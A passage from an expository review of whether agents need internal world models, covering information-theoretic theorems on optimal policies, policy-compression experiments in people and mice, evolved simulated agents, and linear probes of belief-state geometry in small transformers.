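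The environment has n states and m actions, and the reward depends only on the state and is not the same everywhere. The agent sees the state, has no memory and does not randomise, so there are mⁿ possible policies. The observer's prior must be symmetric, meaning that relabelling the actions leaves it unchanged. The mutual information between environment and optimal policy is then exactly

n log₂ m

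The proof has three steps:

1. Take any two policies and swap the effects of their actions wherever they differ. This turns every environment in which one is optimal into an environment in which the other is.
2. By symmetry, all mⁿ policies are therefore equally likely to be optimal.
3. Two policies tie for the best only in a set of environments with zero probability. Learning which policy is optimal therefore picks out one of mⁿ equally likely groups of environments.

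With 2 states, 2 actions and a reward for being in the second state, the policy carries 2 bits. For each state, it shows which action is more likely to lead to the second state, but not how much more likely.

With 10 states and 4 actions, specifying the policy takes 20 bits. The environment has 10 × 4 × 9 = 360 free transition probabilities, each between 0 and 1. An optimal policy for one reward is therefore compatible with many different environments, whereas the agents that Richens and colleagues study determine all the transition probabilities, more precisely as their goals get longer.

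Twenty bits is also the most information any deterministic policy of this kind could carry, because specifying one of the 4¹⁰ policies takes that many. Harwood and colleagues prove that no prior can give more, so the symmetric prior makes an optimal policy as informative as possible, with every entry adding new information. If the observer already knew that one action was always best, learning the policy would add no information.

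The number of bits doesn't measure competence either. The theorem holds for every non-constant reward, including the reverse of the original. The policy that does worst under the original reward does best under the reversed one, so it also carries exactly 20 bits about the environment. Likewise, the amount of information the miswired buttons revealed about their user's goal didn't measure competence.

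### The lookup-table objection

Even if an observer can recover a model from the agent's behaviour, showing that the agent represents the model internally requires a further argument. Suppose an engineer who knows that the door opens seven times in ten writes a list for the robot, with "red" for every r up to 6 and "green" from 7 upwards. The engineer installs the list but not the calculation behind it. The robot makes all the right choices, and an observer can recover the probability from them, but nothing in the robot predicts what the door will do.

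A table that lists an action for every history and goal satisfies the theorem of Richens and colleagues, and a ten-line table satisfies that of Harwood and colleagues. Both papers acknowledge this limit. Richens and colleagues claim that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form of the information inside the agent.

The table does contain the information. The robot's internals produce its choices, so by the data-processing inequality they must contain at least as much information about the environment as the choices do. The point where the list changes from red to green encodes the probability, but getting a prediction from it requires the observer's procedure, which the robot doesn't have. The theorems therefore prove that the internals contain the information, but not that any part of them represents the transition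 or that the agent uses it to predict.

### Brooks's case against representations

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that the world is its own best model. On this view, an agent can look at the world whenever it needs to know something, and intelligent behaviour can emerge from its interaction with the world without explicit representations.

Pak (2023), in *Sensorimotor Contingencies*, describes how someone can catch a high ball without working out its path. The catcher moves so that the ball's image keeps rising at a constant speed and growing at a constant rate, which leads them to where the ball comes down. Pak regards such cases as growing but not yet conclusive evidence that complex behaviour is possible without representations of objects and scenes.

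The usual reply is that agents without an explicit model may have an implicit one. Richens and colleagues prove that they do, but only for agents that succeed at a wide range of long goals. The theorem does not apply to the catcher, who has one task and can keep watching the ball. If the catcher had to decide whether to bet on making more than seven catches in ten, watching the ball would not be enough, because the decision comes before the first throw. A model becomes necessary when an agent has to compare uncertain outcomes before it can observe them.

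Brooks's argument and the theorem are therefore compatible. If an agent can constantly correct itself during a task, its good performance is weak evidence that it has a model, even an implicit one. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, which is right if "model" means information that somebody could extract from the agent. The theorem does not show that a general agent must contain a separate component for prediction, which is closer to what Brooks rejected.

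### Predicting by overwriting

Good prediction doesn't prove that an agent has a model of the hidden world either. Csaky (2026), in *Prediction and Empowerment*, an unreviewed working draft, points out that an agent can predict something perfectly by controlling it. Suppose a coin lies under a cup and an agent has to predict which side will be up in a minute. The agent can look at the coin and remember which side is up, or reach under the cup and place the coin heads up without looking. If it places the coin without looking, its prediction is certain to be right, but its memory contains no information about how the coin lay before.

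An agent needs 10 bits of memory to look at ten coins and remember their states. If it overwrites the coins instead, it can remember the same answer every time, but it must be able to set all ten. A tight memory limit therefore favours overwriting wherever the agent has enough control, and can reduce how much of the world's hidden state the agent reflects.

Csaky's result shows that an agent can predict without knowing the hidden state. The agent still relies on a fact about how the world responds, namely that a coin placed heads up stays that way. Overwriting works only for questions about what the agent can change. If someone might also ask how the coin lay at the start, the agent must look before touching it. As with the gardener's card, the agent must retain more about the world to answer a wider range of questions.

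### Does a memory limit rule out lookup tables?

A complete lookup table quickly becomes too large to store. In a world with 10 states and 4 actions, there are about 10¹⁷ possible ten-step histories, and the table needs an entry for every combination of history and goal. A memory limit might therefore force the agent to replace the table with a model.

For an agent with a single reward, the limit instead favors a table over a model. The table has ten entries of 2 bits each, or 20 bits. A model of the same world, with 8 bits for each of the 360 probabilities, takes 2,880 bits, and the agent also needs a program that plans with it. An agent that may have to go to any of the ten states still needs only ten tables, or 200 bits. It can visit several places in a row by switching tables, using the one for the kitchen first and then the one for the charging station. Separate tables would take up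 more space than the model only if there were more than 144 rewards, and that threshold would be higher if the tables had parts in common that could be stored once.

Goals that require a choice between uncertain outcomes change this calculation, because their number grows extremely fast with depth. A compact agent that handles them all has to exploit the environment that the goals share. For such agents, the shortest descriptions of the policy and of a sufficiently accurate model must also be similar in length, apart from the length of two fixed programs and some allowance for precision. The first program uses the observer's questions to turn the policy into an approximate model, and the second turns an accurate model into a policy by planning.

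This argument supports a match in the amount of information, but not in its form. A scrambled file is about as long as the original, and a compact policy could likewise store the facts about the environment in a form that no part of the agent uses to make predictions. One can reasonably conjecture that compact general agents contain recognisable models, but none of these theorems proves it.

The measures of information flow leave out whatever evolution or training has built into the agent, so even a huge lookup table adds nothing to them. Wentworth's theorem limits what the agent carries from its data to its later choice, and proves that this memory must distinguish different probabilities. The gardener could still look up each symbol in a thick book of instructions. Excluding the book requires a limit on the length of the rule itself. A limit on computing time would favour the book, because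 looking up an answer is usually faster than planning.

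## Tests in people and animals

The calculations for optimal agents apply to people and animals only if their behaviour is close to the trade-off curve. Psychologists have mostly tested this with simple choice tasks, measuring how strongly people's responses depend on what they see. Making responses depend less on what is seen saves information, and psychologists call this "policy compression".

### From key presses to bits

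Suppose a computer shows three pictures equally often, one at a time, and each picture has its own correct key. The experimenter counts how often a person presses each key for each picture. These frequencies estimate the person's policy, and the experimenter uses them to calculate the policy complexity, I(S;A), in bits. The experimenter can then plot the person's complexity and average reward as a point and compare it with the optimal curve for that task.

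Two people can earn the same reward with different complexities. Here, both press the correct key 80% of the time.

| Errors | Correct on pictures 1, 2 and 3 | Policy complexity (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| spread evenly | 80%, 80%, 80% | 0.66 |
| only on picture 3, always with key 1 | 100%, 100%, 40% | 1.08 |

The person with evenly spread errors is exactly on the curve, while the other uses 0.41 bits more than this reward requires. Learning the wrong rule can put a person much further below the curve. Someone who always swaps the keys for two of the pictures has the maximum complexity of 1.58 bits but earns only a third of the reward.

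In a task this symmetrical, being on the curve is weak evidence for an information limit. Someone who knows all three keys but daydreams on 30% of trials and then presses a key at random would also be right 80% of the time, with evenly spread errors, and so would be exactly on the curve.

### Estimates from few trials

With few trials, chance alone makes keys and pictures look related. If a person ignores the pictures and presses all keys equally often, the true complexity is zero. With k pictures, m keys and N trials, the raw counts nevertheless give an average of about

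(k − 1)(m − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

The upward bias in information estimated from raw counts is 0.03 bits for three pictures, three keys and 90 trials, but 0.37 bits for seven pictures, seven keys and 70 trials. Raw counts could therefore make people appear to use more information in larger tasks when they do not.

Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, use the Hutter estimator instead. It starts from a prior that treats all combinations of picture and key alike, then averages the mutual information over all the probabilities those combinations could have, weighted by how well they fit the counts. This does not remove the bias, because mutual information is never negative, so its average is above zero even for somebody who ignores the pictures.

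The prior lowers the estimate for very accurate people. If it adds one imaginary press of every key for every picture, a person who makes no mistakes in 90 trials gets an estimate of 1.22 bits instead of 1.58. This places the person above the curve, which is impossible. A weaker prior would reduce the error. Because of this bias, comparisons between conditions with equal numbers of pictures, keys and trials are more reliable than a person's exact distance from the curve.

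### Habits in three key-pressing tasks

Earlier studies had fitted the theory to existing data, for example on schizophrenia. Lai and Gershman designed new tasks to test the theory. The 200 people they recruited online learned from feedback which of three keys to press for each of three pictures. Everyone did three tasks, each in a control version and a changed version.

| Change | Policy complexity | Average reward |
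|---|---|---|
| one picture appears three times as often as each of the others | no clear difference | higher |
| one key is correct for all three pictures | slightly lower | higher |
| 1 second to respond instead of 2 | lower | lower |

The main prediction is about perseveration, the tendency to repeat an action whatever the situation. Under the optimal policy, an agent chooses between equally good actions by habit, as the forager did at the fork. Here, the two wrong keys for each picture are equally bad. When one picture is especially common, pressing its key becomes part of the habit, so people who make mistakes on the other pictures should press that key more often than the other wrong key. They did, but the effect was small (0.25 and 0.15 standard deviations for the two rarer pictures). People showed no such preference when all three pictures were equally common.

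In the task with a shared key, two of the pictures also had a second key that was just as good. Pressing the shared key every time would have earned the full reward with a policy complexity of zero bits, since it required no information about the picture. People preferred the shared key to the second key by only about 0.3 standard deviations, and their policy complexity was 0.2 standard deviations lower than in the control version. On average, they still distinguished between pictures when they didn't need to. A limit on learning would explain this, because someone who has found a key that always works for a picture has no reason to try another.

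The theory also predicts that people will make simpler and usually more random choices when they have less capacity available. When people had only 1 second to respond, the complexity of their choices fell by half a standard deviation and the choices became more random. They also pressed the most common key more often for the picture where it was wrong, but did not make more mistakes on the other two pictures.

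People with more complex policies took longer to respond, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.67. Lai and Gershman suggest that the brain reads out a coded action at a constant number of bits per second. But complexity alone cannot explain the response times, because people became faster as they learned, even in conditions where their policies became more complex. In the model, response time therefore also depends on how random a person's choices are for the current picture.

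All of these are measurements of behaviour. The models with an information penalty fitted the behaviour better than two learning models without one, but neither of those two included a habit that carries over from one picture to another. A tendency to repeat the most frequent finger movement would also produce many of these mistakes. The comparison is therefore good evidence that overall key frequencies affect choices, but weaker evidence that an information limit is the reason.

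Most participants were below the optimal curve. Lai and Gershman conclude that there are other sources of error and bias, possibly including motor habits and a tendency to repeat recent actions.

### Capacity or effort

A person may use few bits because of a fixed limit or because using more is not worth the effort. Lai and Gershman found that average complexity was about the same in the control versions of all three tasks, and that people who used more information in one task tended to use more in the others. They acknowledge that either explanation fits this result.

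Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025), in *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making*, varied how much people could gain by using more information. That gain depends on time as well as reward. Suppose pressing a key without looking at the picture takes 0.4 seconds and earns 0.375 points on average, while looking first takes 0.9 seconds and earns 0.75. If the next picture appears immediately, pressing without looking earns more per second (0.94 points against 0.83). With a 2-second pause after each response, looking first earns more per second (0.26 points against 0.16).

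| What Liu and colleagues varied | People | Policy complexity was higher with |
|---|---|---|
| pause of 0, 0.5 or 2 seconds | 97 | longer pauses |
| 2, 4 or 6 pictures | 99 | more pictures |
| 2, 6 or 7 pictures | 153 | more pictures |
| small or large reward | 119 | larger rewards |

All three effects agree with the theory. The reward experiment gives the cleanest comparison, because both conditions had 100 trials and the same numbers of pictures and keys, so any bias in the estimates should be similar in both. In it, people used more information when the pay was better, so a fixed capacity is unlikely to be the full explanation.

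Participants were close to the curve in all four experiments. However, each picture had its own key and appeared equally often, so people with evenly spread errors would have been on the curve whatever caused their errors. People also consistently used less information than would have earned the most, even after accounting for time, and this result is more informative. Liu and colleagues explain it by mental effort, which in the best-fitting version increases more with each extra bit of complexity.

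That explanation is less secure than the behavioural results, because Liu and colleagues preregistered the behavioural tests but fitted the cost models afterwards. In the low-reward condition, a win paid 0.025 cents and a loss 0.024, so perfect play over 100 trials could add at most 0.08 cents. People still attended to the pictures. To fit the model, Liu and colleagues had to assume that a correct answer was worth 75% as much to participants as in the high-reward condition, where a win paid 2.5 cents.

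### When randomness has a cost

Policy complexity treats randomness as free. Pressing the same key every time and choosing among four keys at random both have a complexity of zero. Garrido-Pérez, Simoens and colleagues (2026), in *Including the Cost of Irreducible Uncertainty in the Policy Compression Framework*, argue that the random policy should be more demanding because the person must keep all four keys in mind. They propose the cost

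I(S;A) + ηH(A|S)

where η is between 0 and 1. This raises the usual exponential policy to the power 1/(1 − η) before rescaling it, which makes choices less random. The forager at the fork that turned correctly 90% of the time would do so 99% of the time with η = 0.5 and the same β, if its habit were still half left and half right.

The proposal would explain why response times depend on the randomness of a choice as well as on policy complexity. It might also help explain why people fall below the standard curve, but only where their habit favours some actions. If the habit favours all actions equally, the new policy is identical to an ordinary one with a larger β, so it is still on the curve. Garrido-Pérez and colleagues have not yet fitted the model to data. The optimization problem is also no longer concave, so an algorithm may stop at a poor local solution.

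Random behaviour can also be useful. In *Mice adaptively generate choice variability in a deterministic task*, mice earned a reward for choosing the target that made their recent sequence of choices least repetitive, and they learned to vary their choices. Randomness alone therefore does not show that an animal has run out of capacity.

### Mice in a water maze

In *Value-complexity tradeoff explains mouse navigational learning*, Amir, Suliman-Lavie and colleagues (2020) followed mice as they learned to find a hidden platform in a round tank of cloudy water. Each mouse swam four times a day for four days, starting from a different place each time. Untrained mice circled near the wall, while trained ones swam more directly to the platform.

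Amir and colleagues measure the value and complexity of every swim. Value is higher when the mouse reaches the platform quickly and with little force. Complexity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the mouse's movements and those of an untrained mouse. This measure differs from I(S;A) because the untrained mouse's movements serve as a fixed reference.

In normal female mice, value rose quickly towards its maximum. Complexity rose early in training but fell later, which brought the mice close to the bend in the theoretical curve. On the curve itself, higher value never comes with lower complexity, so the late fall suggests that the mice were dropping complexity that brought them no benefit. The theory predicts this kind of economy, but neither males nor females with a mutation in the *Pogz* gene showed the same two stages.

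Physical effort is a strong rival explanation. The model assumes that steering changes a mouse's average movement but not its random variation, which is Gaussian. At each step, the divergence is then

½ (Bu)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (Bu)

where u is the force the mouse applies, B describes how force changes its movement and Σ is the covariance of the random variation. Doubling the force therefore quadruples the complexity. Amir and colleagues intend complexity to measure the computation behind a movement, not muscle activity, but in this model a mouse that saves energy also lowers its complexity.

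The data show signs of this overlap. Normal females swam more slowly on day 4 than on day 2, when their complexity was higher. Mutant females often stopped and floated, which lowered their complexity because floating takes no steering force. The study therefore measures how economically the animals moved, which may or may not result from using less information.

*Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses* measures policy complexity, I(S;A), directly. Mice turned a wheel to show which side a striped pattern was on, and received water for correct answers. They earned nearly the most reward possible at their policy complexity, and their dopamine responses to reward were weaker when complexity was higher. Since the contrast of the patterns varied, limited eyesight could also have lowered the measured complexity by losing information before the mice made a decision.

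Neither experiment tests whether mice represent the layout of their surroundings. *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* comes closer, using mazes in which the start and goal changed on every trial. Over 282,855 choices, mice strongly favoured the shortest available path, in mazes designed to distinguish this from simply heading towards the goal. They showed knowledge of a new maze from the first session. This is good behavioural evidence that mice use the structure of their environment, but the study did not measure or vary an information limit, so it does not show that such a limit causes them to do so.

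### Which tasks a limited agent gives up

A capacity limit can also determine whether an animal becomes a specialist. In *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence*, Turner, Arumugam and colleagues study this in a simulation, without data from people or animals. An agent starts in the centre of a 3 by 3 grid and must reach one of two goals. It sees which goal is active, but its internal states can carry only a limited number of bits about its situation. The limit therefore applies to the agent's representation as well as its behaviour.

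When the goals are on opposite edges, such as up and down, one bit is nearly enough for perfect behaviour, but performance falls sharply below that because no move helps with both goals. Goals in neighbouring corners take more information to reach perfectly, but some moves help with both, so a very limited agent does better with them. The amount of information a task requires is therefore a poor predictor of how badly a limited agent will do it.

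The limited agent specialised in one goal when that goal was closer, and divided its attempts between the two when they were equally easy. Turner and colleagues suggest that small-brained animals should similarly be either specialists or generalists that use one strategy for everything, depending on their environment. They mention mosquitoes, some of which feed mainly on humans and others on many species.

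The all-purpose strategy arises partly because the model scores the limited agent on how well it imitates an optimal one, not on whether it reaches goals. Suppose an agent with no information must make a single choice between two goals, one of which is active 70% of the time. The best imitation chooses that goal 70% of the time and succeeds in 58% of cases, whereas always choosing it would succeed in 70%. On the grid, dividing attempts between directions also helps the agent reach goals, because an agent that only moves up will never reach a goal below it.

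### What people represent while planning

In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022) propose that people simplify their mental picture of a task before planning, keeping only the details worth including. Standard accounts assume that people have a complete picture and use shortcuts to plan within it. Someone's choices do not reveal which details they registered and then ignored, so the researchers asked people about the picture itself.

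In the experiments, people found routes through mazes with several obstacles and then reported how aware they had been of each one. They were more aware of obstacles that mattered for planning a good route. The theory scores a simplified maze by how well a plan based on it works in the real maze, minus a penalty for each detail it includes. If the penalty for each obstacle equals one extra step, a wall that would cause a four-step detour if forgotten is worth including, but a wall in a far corner that doesn't affect the route is not.

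Of the studies in people, this one bears most directly on internal structure. The obstacles people represent depend on both the maze and the goal, as would the distinctions made by an information-limited agent. But the penalty in the theory depends on the number of details in the plan, not the number of bits. A wall that stands in the same place in every maze carries no information but still counts as one detail.

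Another possible explanation is that people remember the obstacles they looked at while tracing a route. According to *How attention shapes simplified mental representations* (2025), it is still unknown how people construct these simplified pictures. Comparing every possible simplification would defeat the purpose of simplifying, because a maze with seven obstacles has 128 of them. TheScienceBreaker's *How do people see, simplify and solve problems* suggests that people could start with the simplest version and add details only as needed.

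### Bits, items or computation

Limits on computation can produce similar simplifications. Van Dijk and colleagues placed sub-goals where new information about the goal starts to guide an agent's actions. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, which includes a study of 806 people, instead explains sub-goals as a way to reduce the work of planning. Both theories predict that people divide long tasks into parts, so observing this does not favor either.

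Working memory is another candidate. *Reward Function Compression Facilitates Goal-dependent Reinforcement Learning* reports six experiments in which people learned less well when there were more possible goals, but better when the goals had a structure they could compress. This fits the idea that people try to use less goal information. The paper's explanation is that compression frees working memory for learning, and that explanation does not require the limit to be measured in bits. Liu and colleagues likewise attribute the mental effort in their tasks to memorising which key goes with which picture.

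Unlike these alternatives, mutual information depends on how often each situation occurs. Lai and Gershman's task with one common picture tests this most directly, but the effect on mistakes was small, and a simple motor habit would also produce it. A better test would keep the habit and the number of bits constant. One group could learn two pictures, each with its own key, and another could learn four pictures, two per key. Perfect play takes 1 bit in both cases and uses each key half the time. If people still made more mistakes with four pictures after extensive practice, the number of associations would matter as well as the number of bits.

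The evidence therefore supports the view that people generally limit how finely they adapt their behaviour to circumstances, and Ho and colleagues' results extend this to what people represent mentally. The evidence does not yet establish that the resource they are saving is information, measured in bits. The studies of policy compression in people also share an author, Samuel Gershman, so replications by other groups would be valuable.

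## What evolved agents and trained networks keep inside

Psychologists have to infer what happens inside people from their key presses or reports. With a simulated agent or an artificial network, researchers can record every internal state at every step. They can also change a state and see how this affects behaviour.

### Agents that catch falling blocks

In *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012) argue, against Brooks, that complex behaviour depends on representations. They tested this by evolving simulated agents on a task that requires memory.

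The agent moves along the bottom row of a 20 by 20 grid while blocks fall diagonally, one at a time. It has to catch blocks two cells wide and avoid blocks four cells wide. Its four sensors point upwards, with a two-cell gap in the middle where a small block can disappear from view. Only three of the eight possible sensor readings reveal a block's size, and none reveals which way it is drifting, so the agent has to combine readings from different moments.

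Marstaller and colleagues measure representation as

R = I(E;M|S)

where E describes the environment, M is the state of the agent's hidden and motor units, and S is the state of its sensors. E records four yes-or-no features: whether any sensor is active, which side the block is on, whether it is large, and which way it is moving. R is the information the agent's internal state adds to what its sensors currently supply. A camera that holds only the image now on its chip has an R of zero.

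R is conditional on the sensors, so it excludes whatever the agent can currently see. The eight-state counter that kept time with the lighthouse beam has an R of 3 bits when the agent's sensor is covered. If the sensor shows the beam's direction, R falls to zero, even though the counter has not changed.

R can also be positive when the memory alone contains no information about the environment. Suppose a block is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The agent picks a side at random and remembers it, and its sensor shows only whether the block is on the same side. On its own, the remembered side reveals nothing about the block, but together with the sensor it reveals the block's side, so R is 1 bit. This is the same synergy as between the hallway lamp and its switches.

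Marstaller and colleagues ran evolution 200 times for each of two kinds of controller, with 10,000 generations per run.

| | Markov brains | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | binary, connected by logic gates | continuous, connected by weighted sums |
| Runs with a perfect final score | 18 | 0 (the best got 77 of 80 trials right) |
| Average R during evolution | rose | rose less |
| Correlation between final R and score | 0.55 | −0.10, not significant |
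| Information from sensors to next action | rose, then fell | rose slightly |

The Markov brains support the idea that better agents represent more. As they improved, their actions depended less on what they were sensing and more on their internal states. But the neural networks with a higher R did not do better, which is a reason for caution. Marstaller and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which networks with fixed wiring became fitter while R stayed about the same.

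R was larger for the environment two steps earlier than for the current one. The agents therefore kept a record of the recent past, which suits a task where detecting a block's direction takes at least two steps. All of them had ten hidden units and no penalty for using them, so the rise in R reflects the demands of the task and not a tightening limit on memory.

### Information for the observer and for the agent

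R depends on the features the experimenter chooses, so Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, calls it extrinsic information, meaningful to the investigator but not necessarily to the agent. She also objects that R measures only correlation, so a hidden unit could record the block's size perfectly and still have no influence on how the agent moves. Even the agents with ten hidden units reached an R of only about 0.6 bits, so they seem to need little information about these features beyond what their sensors supply.

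Her own example uses agents with smaller brains, of at most four hidden units, that had to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. After 60,000 generations, 13 of 50 populations had produced a perfect agent. Six of these had feedback connections and seven did not.

Albantakis proposes examining what the state of each part implies about the system's own past and future. For example, if a logic gate switches on only when both its inputs are on, finding it on rules out three of the four possible earlier states of those inputs. Measuring this requires putting the system into all its possible states, which separates causes from correlations, but does not require a list of external features.

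She then applies integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that assigns a system a quantity Φ, roughly the information lost by cutting the system at its weakest point. A brain without feedback has a Φ of zero, so under this theory it is not a unified agent. Two brains can therefore catch the same blocks even though only one could have goals of its own. The experimenter's selection rule set the goal of catching small blocks.

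The conclusion about goals is only as strong as the theory behind Φ, and Albantakis adds that even the integrated brains are far from having intrinsic goals. Her objections to R do not depend on that theory. Her causal objection suggests a direct test, forcing a unit into a different state to see whether the agent moves differently.

She also notes that a brain without feedback could in principle perform any task if it had enough units, but one with feedback needs fewer. In a harder task that required more memory, the agents evolved more integrated brains. This fits the idea that scarce resources shape internal structure, but the comparison varied the difficulty of the task, not the number of units available.

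### Reading a network with a probe

In trained networks, the usual tool is a probe, a simple formula that tries to read a chosen quantity from the network's activity. Researchers build one in four steps:

1. Run the network on many inputs and record its internal activity a for each.
2. Calculate the quantity b that the network might represent for each input.
3. Using some of the inputs, find the matrix W and vector c that make Wa + c as close as possible to b.
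4. Test the formula on the remaining inputs.

A probe of this kind is linear, so it can only add up activities with fixed weights. A more flexible probe might compute something that the network does not. For example, if a network stores two bits separately, a probe that can multiply can compute whether they differ, even if the network never compares them. A successful linear probe shows only that the information is available in a simple form, not that the network uses it.

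### Belief states in transformers

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) applied this method to small transformers, the type of network behind large language models, in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. A transformer learns to predict the next symbol, or token, in a sequence. At each position it has a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to.

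The training sequences came from hidden Markov processes, in which an unseen state changes at random and produces the tokens. Predicting them well requires a belief state, calculated here from the tokens so far.

Two beliefs can give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. Suppose a process repeats the pattern "0, 1, random digit", and an observer joins at an unknown point. If the observer sees 0 and then 1, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the one after it is 0. If the observer sees 1 and then 0, the next digit is again equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after it has a 75% chance of being 1. A network trained only to predict the next token must still represent these cases differently, because the difference affects later predictions.

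In the main experiment, the process had three hidden states, so a belief about the current state consists of three probabilities that add up to one and can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The beliefs produced by all possible sequences form a fractal in this triangle. Using a linear probe, Shai and colleagues found the same fractal in a plane within the 64-dimensional residual stream. It emerged gradually during training, and it was still visible when they fitted the probe to only 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the probe placed every input at the centre of the triangle.

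For this process, however, the next-token probabilities have nearly the same geometry as the beliefs, so the network might represent only its immediate prediction. A second process produces two random bits, followed by a third that shows whether they differ. It can distinguish the two explanations because many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs well (R² = 0.95) but distances between next-token probabilities poorly (R² = 0.31). Here R² is the share of variation explained and is unrelated to the measure R.

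The full pattern appeared only when the probe read all the layers together. The final layer can drop any distinction that does not affect the next token, much as the agent could forget which door it had taken once it was through.

This match is geometric, the kind of mirroring that the theorems on internal models leave open. Prediction alone does not require it. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the second process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The objective explains why the network distinguishes the beliefs, but their linear arrangement must have another cause, such as the architecture or the way training adjusts the weights.

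### How attention bends the geometry

The architecture's influence is visible partway through the calculation. A Bayesian observer updates a belief one token at a time, and each update depends on the belief before it. A transformer instead processes all earlier tokens in parallel through a mechanism called attention, which adds up a weighted contribution from each. According to Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, the closest that attention can come to the Bayesian calculation is

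π + Σ [P(current state | one earlier token) − π]

where π is the belief before any token and the sum runs over all the tokens so far.

This differs from a true belief, as the hidden bit from the discussion of memory shows. In that example, one report of a 1 raised the belief from 50% to 90%, and a second raised it to 98.8%. The formula adds 40 percentage points for each report, so two reports would give 130%, which is impossible for a probability.

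Piotrowski and colleagues found this distortion in single-layer transformers. Immediately after attention, the network's activity formed a fractal that differed from the belief pattern but closely matched the formula. The next stage, which can apply nonlinear functions, turned this fractal into the belief pattern.

The intermediate code also reflects the environment. In one of the processes studied, a token's influence on the hidden state fades by 45% per step, and the attention weights faded at the same rate. The architecture makes the tokens' contributions add up and the data determine how quickly older ones lose weight, and neither effect requires a shortage of memory.

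### Worlds made of independent parts

Suppose two hidden coins are independent, and an observer believes that the first shows heads with a probability of 90% and the second with 20%. The observer can store these two numbers, or list the probabilities of all four combinations (18%, 72%, 2% and 8%). Such a list can vary in three dimensions, because its four entries must add up to one. The difference in size between the two representations grows quickly with the number of coins.

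In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether a transformer learns one joint code for all combinations of several independent processes or a separate code for each process. They ran five processes in parallel and combined their outputs into a single token, so nothing in the data labelled the individual processes. The joint code needs 242 dimensions, while the separate codes need 10 in total. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activity, compared with about 100 before. The network represented the processes in nearly perpendicular directions.

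The experiment comes close to varying a limit. The residual stream had 120 dimensions in the smaller networks, too few for the full joint code, and 480 in the larger ones, which is ample. The results were similar, so the compact code does not require a shortage of dimensions. Training also did not include weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, so the compact code does not require that either.

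The bias toward separate codes persisted even when it made predictions less accurate. Shai and colleagues replaced a fraction of the tokens with random ones. An observer cannot tell which tokens are genuine, so its beliefs about the parts become linked. Suppose a message says that two fair coins both show heads, but half of all messages are random. Each coin then has a 75% chance of showing heads. Separate codes give the product of these chances, 56%, as the chance that both show heads, but the correct figure is 62.5%.

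At every noise level, the transformers' internal code first settled at about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. At higher noise levels, the code later expanded and recovered the lost accuracy. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in bias toward separating the parts. Such a bias explains the order of events better than a capacity limit does, because the networks had spare dimensions when they adopted the less accurate code.

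Recurrent networks update a single memory at each step. Small ones also concentrated their activity in about ten dimensions, but larger ones spread it over more dimensions. Width may therefore matter more for these networks, although changing it can also change how training proceeds.

In all these networks, the belief about each part corresponds exactly to a prediction of that part's next output. The results therefore show how a network arranges its predictions, but they are not further evidence that it stores beliefs beyond the next token.

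### Changing one belief at a time

*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) provides causal evidence from transformers trained on the actions of two simulated agents that respond to each other. Linear probes recovered the belief about each agent's hidden state almost perfectly (R² ≥ 0.992), and the two beliefs occupied separate parts of the residual stream.

They then replaced the part that encoded one belief with the corresponding activity from a different sequence. If the network uses that part, its next prediction should become the one a Bayesian observer would make with the new belief. The replacement closed about 98% of the gap between the old prediction and this target, and partial replacements gave intermediate predictions. Albantakis found that R lacked this kind of test. But the replacement did not work for every process, so researchers cannot always steer the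 network by changing a belief they can read from it.

Finding a separate code for each agent in a network does not show that the world consists of those agents. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any joint sequence of two variables can come from two agents in a feedback loop, and the same sequence may allow several such divisions. Which division a network will adopt is still unknown.

The network in this experiment is also an observer, since it predicts two agents without acting. For a network that acts, Baltieri and colleagues argue that researchers must first ask whether an internal state belongs to a model of the environment, the agent or both together. Their hidden-bit example suggests a way to tell, because just before a reset, only a model of the environment under all possible actions has to distinguish between different beliefs about the bit.

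All these networks are small, and the researchers know the process that generated the data. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* looks for similar patterns in large language models, where the true beliefs are unknown.

The 2026 paper uses sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It then searches for groups of features that form a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. Such a shape can be misleading, because features for the beginning, middle and end of a sentence could form a triangle without representing any uncertainty. Only one group passed both a prediction test and an intervention test, and the paper describes its findings as preliminary.

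### When the network receives less

Ehrlich and colleagues also restricted what the network could observe. An ideal observer who sees both agents' actions needs 8 dimensions to track them, but needs about 22 if one agent's actions are hidden. Similarly, someone who hears only one side of a phone call has to consider what the speaker is thinking together with what the other person may have said.

The trained networks followed this pattern. On average, 16 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in their activity when they received both agents' actions, compared with 27 when they received only one agent's. In all ten comparisons, the number was higher when one agent's actions were hidden.

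The random tokens in the experiment with five parts also reduced what the network received, and the code eventually grew there too. A tighter limit on sensing can therefore make the internal code larger and separate the parts of the world less cleanly, so not every informational limit simplifies an agent's representations.

### A control for the effect of a limit

The width of a network limits the number of dimensions, which is different from limiting bits. The two codes for the independent coins contain the same information, because each can be calculated exactly from the other. A limit in bits therefore gives no reason to prefer the two numbers to the list of four, but a limit on dimensions does.

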